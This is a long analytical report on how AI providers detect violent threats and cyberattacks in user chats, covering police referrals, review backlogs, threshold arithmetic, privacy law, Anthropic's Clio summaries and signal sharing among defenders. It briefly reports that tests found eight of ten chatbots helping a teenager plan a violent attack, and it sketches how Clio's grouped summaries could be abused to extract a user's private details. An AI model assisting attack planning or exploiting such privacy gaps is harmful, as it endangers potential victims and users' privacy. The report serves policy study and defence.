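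After the first Mother Jones report in September, British Columbia's attorney general asked Ottawa to amend the criminal law to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

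### An arrest in Florida

OpenAI did call the authorities about a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report that draws partly on Futurism. In March 2026 the man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted her hobbies and the places she often went. He planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports facility and, if she rejected him, shoot her and then himself. He also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun and had sent her pictures of guns.

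OpenAI's staff reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to investigators in Florida. Police arrested him, and he lost his job. He later pleaded guilty, and a court gave him eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

The man had named a victim, a place, a weapon and a deadline, so he would almost certainly have met OpenAI's old threshold. The case shows that a chatbot company's referral can reach local police in time for an arrest. It provides little evidence about vaguer cases like Van Rootselaar's, the kind the new criteria are supposed to catch.

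It also shows why a prevented attack can rarely be proved, since no attack follows an intervention whether or not it was needed. The man's lawyer said he didn't own any guns. He may have been lying to ChatGPT about them, in which case he might never have gone to the car park, or he may have intended to buy one. His guilty plea establishes that he committed a crime, but not that he would have killed anyone.

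Evidence of preparation can reduce the uncertainty about whether an attack would have happened. If the police find a loaded gun and a map of a school, an attack was more likely than if they find only an angry man with no weapon or plan. A provider could ask the police what they found and publish the share of referrals that turned up weapons or a written plan. That share would help show whether the provider is referring dangerous people, though not how many attacks were prevented.

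Researchers could also compare users who just met the threshold for being reported to the police with users who just missed it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. But attacks are so rare that even thousands of users might not be enough to show a difference.

### Over 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or just over two a day. The company wrote that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

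The post leaves out most of what readers need to judge that claim. Rijo points out that it doesn't give the countries or agencies that received the referrals, the number of arrests or charges, or a figure for any earlier quarter. It also omits how many referrals concerned threats against particular people and how many users or conversations they came from. The new criteria may have changed a great deal if OpenAI made 20 referrals in the same quarter of 2025, but very little if it made 180.

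OpenAI supports its claim with links to two news stories, one about cyberstalking in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian police allege that for two months the farmer talked with ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released under court supervision on 13 August, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

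He was released after 54 days, so his detention began around 20 June. OpenAI apparently made this referral before the third quarter began, so the case is not among the 200.

The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not tell whether he had raised the subject of violence himself or was going along with a story the chatbot had developed. A referral should include both sides of the conversation, because the chatbot's replies may make the user look more or less dangerous.

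OpenAI publishes figures more regularly on other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child safety reports that the company sent to an American centre for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. It also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. Child abuse images are easier to report in bulk than violent conversations, because possessing the images is generally illegal whatever the owner intends, while reporting a conversation requires a guess about what the user will do.

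OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company says it will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but has not committed to publishing referrals by country, bans or any measure of how often reviewers are wrong. The most useful additions would be the number of cases reviewers considered and rejected, the time from the first flag to the referral, and what the police found.

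### How much the reviewers can read

The number of referrals also depends on how many conversations people have time to review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

In an invented example, software flags 3,000 conversations a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each. That is 500 hours of reading a day, or the work of about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. If the company has 30 reviewers, they can read 1,440 a day, so the backlog grows by 1,560 a day and reaches nearly 11,000 after a week. If the reviewers take conversations in order of arrival, a new one will then wait more than seven days.

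The Florida man gave himself until the end of the month, so a week's delay could have used up much of the time available to stop him. A provider can have software put the most urgent conversations first, but then somebody like Van Rootselaar, who gave no date, may stay near the back of the review queue. Lowering the software's threshold without hiring more reviewers lengthens the queue for everybody.

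### What leakage can and cannot predict

People who study targeted violence call it "leakage" when an attacker reveals his intentions before the attack. He may tell a friend, post a threat online or, now, describe the plan to a chatbot.

Several recent attackers left traces of this kind. The man behind the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and evading the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. After a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI found an account that it believed belonged to the suspect. Mother Jones (2026) quotes the company as saying that it shared the account with the police after it learned of the shooting in late April 2025.

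Such cases suggest that chatbot records can contain leakage, but they can't show how often it occurs, because articles about attackers and chatbots leave out the attackers who never used one. To measure the rate, researchers would have to look at every attacker in some period, including those who used no chatbot, and count how many disclosed their plans.

Even with a reliable figure of this sort, a reviewer would not know how worried to be about a particular message. Suppose that ten people committed serious attacks in a year and eight of them told a chatbot beforehand, a disclosure rate of 80%. If 20,000 users in all made such statements that year, most of them out of anger, despair or interest in crime fiction, then only one in 2,500 went on to attack anybody. If 800 users made them, one in 100 did, and the disclosure rate would still be 80%.

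Studies of past attackers can estimate the disclosure rate, which is the share of attackers who talked about violence beforehand. They cannot show what share of users who talk about violence go on to attack, because they leave out the people who talked about it and then did nothing.

OpenAI is better placed than outside researchers to estimate how often users banned for violent content later commit violence. It could count the accounts it has banned for such content and ask police forces how many of the owners were later charged with a violent crime. The estimate would still be uncertain, because referring a user to the police may prevent the violence, and users who make threats without giving a real name would be hard to track.

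### Where to set the threshold

A provider has to set its threshold without knowing these probabilities, but some arithmetic shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack if nobody intervenes, *e* the chance that a police visit would stop the attack, *M* the cost of a missed attack and *W* the cost of a wrongful visit. A referral does more good than harm, on average, if

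*p* × *e* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

The left side is the harm a visit can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the harm it can be expected to do to someone who was never going to attack. The two are equal when

*p* = *W* / (*W* + *eM*)

Suppose that a wrongful visit does 1 unit of harm, a missed attack does 100, and a visit stops half of all attacks. A visit is then justified if the chance of an attack is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a missed attack does 1,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 1/501, or about 0.2%. Both thresholds are far below the probability at which a reviewer would say that the user will probably attack.

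Now suppose that reviewers sort the worrying users into three groups, each of which contains ten future attackers.

| Strength of evidence | Users | Chance of attack | Attacks prevented | Wrongful visits | Net benefit if a missed attack costs 100 | Net benefit if a missed attack costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 10% | 5 | 90 | 410 | 4,910 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 1% | 5 | 990 | −490 | 4,010 |
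| Weak | 10,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 9,990 | −9,490 | −4,990 |

Adding the moderate group would double the attacks prevented, from five to ten, but raise the number of visits from 100 to 1,100. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a wrongful visit. Someone thinking of the eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge will weigh the two differently from someone thinking of an innocent man facing armed officers, and the formula can't determine which weighting is right.

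The best threshold also depends on what happens after the referral. Suppose a mental health worker visits instead of the police. A visit does only 0.2 units of harm when the user is harmless, but visits stop only a quarter of attacks. If a missed attack does 100 units of harm, visits to the moderate group prevent 250 units of harm and cause 198. A gentler response can therefore be worthwhile for users who should not be reported to the police.

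### Arguments about a lower threshold

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police may know things the provider doesn't. The police knew about the fire at Van Rootselaar's home, which a reviewer at OpenAI had no obvious way of learning about, but they hadn't seen the messages that the reviewer could read. The fire and the messages may not have been alarming enough separately, and nobody can combine them if the provider has to wait until its own evidence is conclusive.

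Requiring a threat to be imminent also works badly for some attacks. Van Rootselaar had months to prepare, and the Finnish attacker spent months refining his plan. An attacker may never send a message that gives a date, however long the provider waits. The harm from a missed attack is irreversible, whereas an apology and compensation can repair some of the harm from a mistaken visit.

But some mistaken referrals do serious damage. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, he lost 54 days of his life because of conversations with a chatbot. Police visits can go badly wrong when the person is in a mental crisis, and people in crisis are among those most likely to write alarming messages. Someone could also type threats under another person's name to send the police to that person's home.

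Many more referrals could make the useful ones harder to find. If police learned that only one chatbot report in 1,000 was useful, they would probably treat all of them as routine, even one that named a victim and a date.

A lower threshold for reporting users to the police might also give providers fewer warning signs. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might make such reports, Al-Sibai described people as "incensed". Users who expect to be reported may stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, or take them to a privately run model that nobody monitors. The provider would then no longer see those warning signs, and some of the users would lose a source of help.

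The case for lowering the threshold is stronger for human review and modest interventions than for police visits. For a user like Van Rootselaar, a provider could ask a trained police contact to check whether the person is already known to officers or has access to guns. Officers would visit only if the check found something. In her case it would have found at least the fire, if that had happened by June 2025. But the police would then hold records on many people who had only written something disturbing, and they would need rules about when to delete those records.

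## What monitoring costs in privacy

To find a few attackers, a provider has to run software over everyone's conversations, including those about a lump, a divorce or an unpaid debt. File-scanning services have less of this problem because their users choose which files to hand over. VirusTotal tells users in its terms, in capital letters, to upload only what they wish to share publicly, according to Carrier Management (2019).

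Companies have still leaked confidential documents through VirusTotal. Otorio, an Israeli security company, found thousands of unprotected files from drug, car, food and industrial companies while studying malware there. Some were factory blueprints, which Otorio's chief executive said would show an attacker how to get onto the production floor. Otorio did not find that anyone had used the documents in an attack. VirusTotal replied that it screens customers before giving them access and removes files uploaded by mistake.

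Automatic uploads have caused other leaks. ThreatDown's *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads* describes a March 2022 warning from the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, that some organisations' systems were sending suspicious email attachments to VirusTotal, including the BSI's own restricted security warnings. Other scanning services have exposed documents too. Techzine's *Uploading to malware-scanning websites leads to data leaks* reports that researchers at the security company Cyjax collected more than 200 documents from three services with public feeds. Most were invoices and purchase orders, but some were legal papers, insurance forms and government documents containing personal information.

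A company can prevent such leaks by keeping its documents off the scanner, but chatbot users have to send the model their questions to get answers. Lawyers on a 2026 conference panel, summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, argued that chats may be even more sensitive than a phone's location history, since people write to chatbots about their illnesses, beliefs and relationships.

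### Who reads a chat, and how long it lasts

A user loses much less privacy when software scores a message and keeps no copy than when a stranger reads it. Adding automatic checks can greatly reduce the number of users whose chats staff read, with little loss in detection. In the earlier example of a million accounts, staff who read everything the first detector flagged would read the private conversations of nearly 37,000 harmless users. Two more automatic checks might reduce that number to as few as 51.

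OpenAI also uses software to screen conversations before people review them. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes the company as saying that "a small team trained on our usage policies" reviews the conversations of users who are planning to harm others. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, adds that worrying activity appears in a channel called AutoInvestigator on OpenAI's internal messaging system.

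Reviewers may look beyond the chat. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, said that judging a threat involves finding out where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to carry it out. An innocent user whose chat is flagged may have a stranger going through their social media. A rule that confined reviewers to the flagged messages would prevent this, but it would also make it harder for them to tell someone writing a novel from someone able to carry out an attack.

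Users cannot easily learn how these decisions work. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) complains that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast or at what threshold. A provider has a reason to keep its exact threshold secret, since an attacker could try to stay just below it. That reason applies much less to who reads flagged chats and how long the company keeps them.

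The lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) point out in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that how long a chat is kept depends on the provider, the type of account and the user's settings. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps even "temporary" chats for 30 days.

A provider that deletes chats quickly can lose the information that identifies an attacker's target. Suppose an attacker asks on 1 March how a particular hospital's staff log in, and on 10 April asks for help with a fake login page without naming the hospital. If the provider deletes chats after 30 days, it can see on 10 April that someone is building a phishing page, but it no longer knows which hospital to warn.

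A provider could instead keep only what its software flags and delete everything else. Magnet, the detector that follows a user across sessions, works from a list of potentially harmful outputs, so it may not need the full conversations. But the provider could no longer search old chats for attackers the software missed, so it could not measure how many there were.

Courts can also override a provider's deletion rules. In May 2025, the judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. According to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026), OpenAI objected that this meant keeping billions of conversations and went against users' expectations. The court later scaled the order back, but Suarez and Mieczkowski note that the parties could still demand the data OpenAI had already preserved. Data a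 provider stores for security may therefore end up in an unrelated lawsuit.

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores none of their prompts. Software can still check each request as it arrives and block it, but the provider can't connect it with last week's requests, and an investigator who receives a tip has nothing to search. These contracts could also protect people who steal a customer's key. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one Claude customer's stolen key for about three weeks, and Anthropic would have had much less evidence if the key had come from a customer whose prompts weren't stored. Storing only flagged requests would be a reasonable compromise.

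### Summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to show what people use Claude for without having staff read individual chats. According to *Clio* (2024) and a later analysis, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), it works in several steps:

1. A language model notes the main features of each chat, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software turns these notes into lists of numbers and groups similar chats together.
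3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again leaving out private information.
4. Clio discards groups with too few users or chats, for example fewer than 50 chats.
5. Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, where 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names.

Clio also sorts the groups into broad categories, so staff can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something more specific.

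The minimum group size protects individuals, but it also hides rare attackers. If 12 hackers ask about a new flaw in hospital software, their group is too small to appear in Clio's summaries. If 400 ask, staff learn that interest in the flaw is growing, but not who asked or which hospitals they had in mind. The summaries can therefore support a warning about a trend, but warning a particular hospital requires a system that can look at individual accounts.

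Grouped summaries can also leak private information, and *CLIOPATRA* concerns ways to extract it. In principle, someone with many accounts could submit dozens of chats resembling one that a particular person probably wrote. The group would then be large enough to avoid being discarded, and its summary might include details from that person's real chat. Clio's other protections depend on language models noticing and removing private details, which they won't always do.

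### When an American provider may report a user

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies may disclose their users' communications. It also sets the rules the government must follow to demand them, as Lawfare explains. Section 2702 has an emergency exception that lets a provider give communications to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay".

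This exception suits threats of violence better than cyberattacks. The hospital attacker wants passwords, and stealing them puts nobody's life in obvious danger unless he also plans to shut down systems that patients depend on. The exception also covers only disclosures to government, so the provider could not use it to send the chat to the hospital.

The Act has other exceptions. A provider may disclose communications as needed to protect its own rights or property. It may also give the police communications that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but a company that deliberately searches for misuse would have difficulty arguing that it obtained them inadvertently. Technology companies often rely on consent sought through their privacy policies. De Mello Barreto (2025) notes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that critics often question whether such consent is legally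 sufficient.

Courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbots, and Colorado Lawyer wrote in mid-2026 that there appeared to be no reported decision directly on the question. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act does cover them, because courts have for over 20 years treated the exchange between a person's browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end. Federal agents also cited the Act when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT records, though she concedes that they may have copied standard wording. The Perkins Coie panel agreed that the Act probably applies, but warned that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated.

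If the Act covers chatbots, a provider can voluntarily disclose a chat only if an exception applies, and the police generally need a warrant to demand it. If the Act doesn't cover them, providers could warn people more freely, but users would have to rely on the Constitution and company policy for privacy.

According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI gives user content to the police only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", a weaker requirement because a subpoena usually doesn't need a judge's approval. Both policies cover requests from the police and do not stop a company from reporting a user on its own initiative, as OpenAI did more than 200 times in the third quarter of 2026.

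### Why compulsory scanning could backfire

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not from searches by private companies. But if the government orders or strongly encourages a company to search its users' chats, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The search would then ordinarily need a warrant. A provider can't get one for every user it scans, so a defendant could ask the court to exclude what the scan found.

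American law on child sexual abuse images was written to avoid this problem. Companies have to report the images they find but don't have to look for them. De Mello Barreto writes that appeals courts have accepted this arrangement, and he quotes one as saying that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". Park (2025) makes the same distinction in the Columbia Law Review.

Zadig worries that a legal duty to report suspicious chats would turn companies into government agents. The rulings on abuse images suggest that courts could uphold a law that only requires reporting. His objection is stronger if the law also specifies what companies should scan for.

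If companies must report the misuse they find but don't have to look for it, they can avoid the duty by not looking. De Mello Barreto compares Meta's Facebook and WhatsApp. Meta reports abuse images that it finds on public Facebook feeds, but encryption prevents it from seeing what people send on WhatsApp. AI companies could similarly move their models onto users' own devices, or use encryption that lets a model process text the company cannot read. Either change would protect privacy very well but end most of the early warning that providers can give.

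Another option is to make providers keep certain records without handing them to the government. American banks have had to do this since 1970, and they must also report transactions above a set size. The Supreme Court upheld the banking law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. De Mello Barreto thinks chats may need stronger protection, since they can reveal intimate thoughts that bank records don't.

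The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* supports his view. The Court ruled 6–3 that police had carried out a search when they obtained phone location data from Google. It rejected the argument that people give up their privacy by letting a company hold their data, and likened a user's location history to "a personal journal". Suarez and Mieczkowski think this reasoning also applies to chats, but they stress that the case was about location and did not decide that question. A month before the ruling, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found no federal decision on whether users can expect privacy in their chatbot histories.

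### Europe's duty to report threats to life

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. A company can justify security monitoring on the ground of "legitimate interests" if it needs the data and the user's rights don't outweigh that need. The regulation's preamble gives network security and reporting possible crimes to the authorities as examples. The company must still use no more data than it needs and delete the data when the need ends.

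Information about health, religion, politics or sex life has extra protection, and legitimate interests alone do not justify using it. A provider can therefore justify checking the internet address behind a login more easily than scanning a conversation about someone's depression. But a provider that scans every chat for attackers can't avoid scanning such conversations.

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, makes some disclosures compulsory. Under *Article 18*, if a hosting service learns of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. The crime has to be likely but need not be imminent, so the duty could apply earlier than OpenAI's own threshold. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), which argues for a broader reporting duty in the United States,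 describes the European rule as one for large platforms, but Article 18 sets no minimum size.

The duty covers chatbots only if they are hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT qualifies, because users write the prompts and expect to find them again later. They cite an opposing argument by Hacker and colleagues from 2023, that the model produces the text rather than the user. That argument is about the model's replies, but a user who plans to kill someone will usually reveal it in a prompt, so Lorente and Gardhouse's argument is more relevant to early warning. Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, also thinks chatbots already fit the definition.

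The European Commission has not settled the matter. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, calling it a "hybrid service" (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*). The designation brings duties such as risk assessments and independent audits from January 2027, but the Act doesn't say whether a search engine is a hosting service. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, it is also unclear whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately. Until the question is settled, a provider that stores chats takes a legal risk if it knows of a threat to a European's life and tells no one.

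Even if Article 18 covers chatbots, it would not cover most cyberattacks, because crimes like password theft rarely endanger anyone's life. It also applies only once a provider becomes aware of a threat, and the Act rules out a general obligation to monitor users. Like the American law on abuse images, Article 18 requires providers to report what they find but not to search for it.

### What could go wrong for harmless users

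The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warns that without privacy protections people would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help. It wants the police to need a warrant to obtain chat logs. That rule would ease people's fear of police browsing through their chats, but they could still fear that the provider will report them to the police.

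Two of Anthropic's reports to the police show how that fear could spread. Brinsa, drawing on news reports, describes a Florida woman who told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff read them, and the company contacted the police. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators she used Claude as a diary. In the other case, a San Francisco man claimed to own a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later said he was joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him.

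Brinsa does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case. A reviewer can't tell from such messages whether the writer means them. But other people who use a chatbot as a diary may hear of the arrest and stop, including many who would never hurt anyone.

People in a mental health crisis have the most to lose if monitoring stops them from confiding in chatbots. In 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. It is hard to separate self-harm from threats to others when someone threatens both, like the Florida man who planned to shoot his former girlfriend and then himself. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises a proposal to use 988, the American crisis line, as a possible source of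 support in cases linked to a crisis. Providers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities after human review. They would also have to publish and follow a policy for such cases.

Mistakes will also affect some groups more than others. Google's probe, for example, would flag security professionals far more often than accountants. Anthropic's search of activity linked to research institutions in adversarial states brought civilian scientists under scrutiny because of where they worked. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, says false positives include fiction writers and researchers who test chatbots with realistic threats. An average error rate for all users hides these differences, so providers should measure false alarms separately for each language, country and common type of work.

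A tool for finding attackers can also be used to find other people. In September 2025, federal agents were looking for a suspect in a child exploitation case whom they knew only by an online name. He had told an undercover investigator about two of his ChatGPT prompts, which had nothing to do with the crime. One asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agents obtained a warrant that identified the user by his prompt and ChatGPT's replies, and ordered OpenAI to hand over his name, internet addresses and other records.

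Pfefferkorn fears that the police could use the same method to demand a list of everyone who asked a certain question. They have made similar demands for location data, asking Google which phones had been near a crime scene, and such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those Google received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. An AI provider could do the same with its chats, but then it couldn't search old prompts for the domain name of a hacker's control server either.

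### The case for monitoring

Marple thinks a threat is easier to judge in a chat than in a search for "how to bomb", because the chat has much more context. He thinks the police should decide which threats are credible, and the law should require AI companies to file suspicious-activity reports as banks do. He suspects that companies are reluctant to volunteer chats that show their product helping someone plan an attack. *Closing the Reporting Gap* similarly argues that experts rather than providers should screen harmful content.

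Penalizing companies for failing to report would take a difficult decision away from their staff, but it would send many more harmless people's chats to the government. A company that faces no penalty for reporting too much will report whenever it is in doubt. Mike German, a former FBI agent, told The New York Times that the police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable".

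Kaun, who works for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, bases her case on the group's tests of ten popular chatbots. Eight would help a teenager plan a violent attack, and most failed to connect a series of prompts that together amounted to a plan. A provider can fix this failure to connect prompts only if its software analyzes the whole conversation, which requires more scanning but not necessarily more reading by people. Most of her proposals concern audits, risk assessments and protection for minors rather than reports to the police.

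De Mello Barreto has the best answer to the fear that monitoring will spread to other uses. He suggests the law could limit scanning to a short list of catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Providers would delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant required them to keep it, and the police could not use it for any other purpose. Users could sue over improper access. These rules might protect privacy better than the present system, in which each company scans and reports as it sees fit. But the list would leave out most phishing and extortion, and probably a threat against a former girlfriend.

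### Three ways to pass on a warning

A provider can further reduce the loss of privacy by limiting what it shares. Sharing only indicators, such as a domain name, reveals less about a user than sharing the account holder's identity or the chat itself.

| What the provider shares | What it exposes | What the recipient can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Little about the user, unless the indicator is a personal email or home internet address | Block the attack or search for signs of it | Useless against most threats of violence |
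| Account identity | The user's name, email address or payment details, and the fact that the provider suspects them | Look for linked accounts, or compare the name with police records | The recipient can't judge the evidence, so a mistake can spread |
| Chat content | Whatever the user wrote, including about other people | Judge the user's intent, target and timing | The user can't take back what the recipient has read |

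Indicators would be enough for the hospital. The provider could say that somebody has copied the hospital's login page, and add the copy's web address if the code contains it. The hospital could warn its staff the same day without learning who had asked for help. If the user turned out to be the hospital's own web developer, the mistake would do him almost no harm.

Sharing identities helps providers recognize an attacker who moves between accounts or companies, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. If one provider wrongly suspects a security tester and passes on her name, she could lose access to several chatbots without finding out why. American law lets providers share basic account records with other companies more freely than chats. European law restricts the records private companies can keep of criminal offences, which could make a shared list of suspected attackers hard to justify.

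Police usually can't stop a threat of violence by blocking a domain name, so they need to know who the user is. They also need some of the conversation to tell whether the user is planning an attack or writing a short story. A provider can send the threatening messages and the chatbot's replies, and leave out unrelated conversations, such as earlier questions about the user's marriage. If the police want the rest, they can ask a judge for a warrant.

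## Sharing signals among providers, defenders and governments

Suppose the man who copied the hospital's login page uses a stolen password to put malware on one of its computers. The malware receives commands from a server at a domain he has registered, called a control domain. The malware keeps losing its connection to the server, so he pastes the code into a chat and asks for help, as TEMP.Zagros did with Gemini. The provider can now see the control domain, but the code contains no reference to the hospital.

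The hospital could use the domain to find the infected computer. Other AI providers could check whether the same man uses their models, and antivirus and firewall companies could block the domain for all their customers. The following example, with invented times, shows how the domain might reach the hospital.

| Step | Who acts | Time taken | What can stop the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the chat | The provider's software | Seconds | The request looks like ordinary debugging |
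| Confirm that the domain is malicious | An investigator at the provider | 6 hours | A long queue, or too little evidence |
| Approve its release | The provider's managers and lawyers | 24 hours | Doubts about the law, or fear of bad publicity |
| Add it to security products | A security company | 12 hours | No contact with the provider, or no trust in its evidence |
| Find the infected computer | The hospital's IT staff | 4 hours | No such product, or nobody on duty to read the alert |

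The hospital finds the computer about 46 hours after the man asked for help, and more than half of that time is spent getting permission. If the provider had authorized investigators in advance to release any control domain they had confirmed, the delay would fall to 22 hours. That would be fast enough for an intruder who stays for weeks, but still too slow for attackers like the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who once took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

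Before confirming the domain, the investigator has to make sure it doesn't belong to a security tester or to a company whose website the attacker has hijacked. The domain's registration date can help, as can earlier reports of attacks and other accounts that have pasted the same domain. Looking it up on a public scanning service is risky, because the attacker may be watching for it there.

The provider doesn't need to know who the victim is. Once a security product blocklists the domain, it can alert any customer whose computers try to contact that domain. Trend Micro protected its customers this way after malware authors checked their domains on Scan4You.

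Attackers can interfere with this last step. Anthropic found that the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 used Windows malware designed to stop an infected computer from receiving security updates, including new detection rules. A firewall elsewhere on the hospital's network could still block the domain.

Some companies can complete most of these steps on their own. Google runs Gemini, owns VirusTotal and employs its own investigators, who compare Gemini's logs with evidence from real break-ins, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on other companies to get a domain into widely used security products.

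### How long the information stays useful

A provider can share indicators, account identities, chats and descriptions of techniques. These differ in how quickly they go out of date and in how much harm a mistake does.

| What the provider shares | How long it stays useful | Harm done by a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Hours to months for blocking, longer for searching old records | Security products block a harmless website or program |
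| Techniques | Often a year or more | Defenders waste time, or their new rules flag ordinary activity |
| Account identity | Until the attacker opens an account with new details | A harmless person may lose access to several services |
| Chat content | Until the attacker changes plans, or longer for an investigation | Strangers read a harmless person's private conversation |

Blocking a control domain helps only while the attacker is using it. GTG-20006 had AI agents that researched and registered domains and set up the servers behind them, so the group could probably replace a blocked domain with little effort. But the hospital can still use an old domain to find intrusions. If it keeps network records for 90 days, it can identify a computer that contacted the domain two months ago and may still be infected.

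Internet addresses on a blocklist need an expiry date. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used ten computers rented from Amazon's cloud service to search for stolen passwords. When a customer gives up such a computer, its address may pass to someone else, and a security company that kept the address on its blocklist would then be blocking the new customer.

Mistakes also spread when companies copy one another's lists. Suppose a provider wrongly reports a web developer's domain to two security companies, and both list it. A third company may take the two listings as independent confirmation, although all the evidence came from one chat. Each entry should therefore name its original source, and the provider should be able to withdraw it everywhere. According to the legal publisher Justia, American law requires the government to have procedures for notifying recipients when an indicator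 it sent them turns out to be wrong, but this rule does not cover indicators that companies send each other.

Descriptions of techniques stay useful for longer because attackers change their methods less often than their domains. The most common techniques in the study by Guru and colleagues hardly changed in a year. Anthropic gave some of the results to Verizon, and is discussing with MITRE how the ATT&CK catalogue could describe attacks that an AI agent runs by itself. But someone has to turn a technique into a detection rule, because a defender can't paste it into a blocklist. An analyst could have done this with the macro that the OilRig group used in both its test files and its real attack.

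### Who shares what in December 2026

Several organisations already pass on warnings about cyberattacks, and others have proposed new ones for AI.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they exchange | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' reports and private notices | Each provider and the recipients it chooses | Indicators, techniques and findings | Running, without published figures on notices |
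| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Flaws in AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities | Running since March 2025, without published figures on volume |
| AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | Not settled | Information about threats to AI security | Under discussion in February 2026, apparently not launched |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Proposed by an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations | AI security incidents and near misses | Draft proposal |
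| Global Signal Exchange | Founded by Google and two non-profit groups | Signs of online scams, such as web addresses | Running since 2024 |
| Early Warning, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | British organisations that register | Alerts about possible attacks on their networks | Running |
| National response teams in the European Union | At least one team in each member state | Threats, software flaws and incidents | Running |

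Providers usually publish reports too late for defenders to use them for blocking. Some of the indicators in Anthropic's September 2026 report may have been about nine months old. Private notices can be much faster. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic shares indicators, techniques and findings with government and industry "on an ongoing basis", but they do not say how many notices it sends or how soon.

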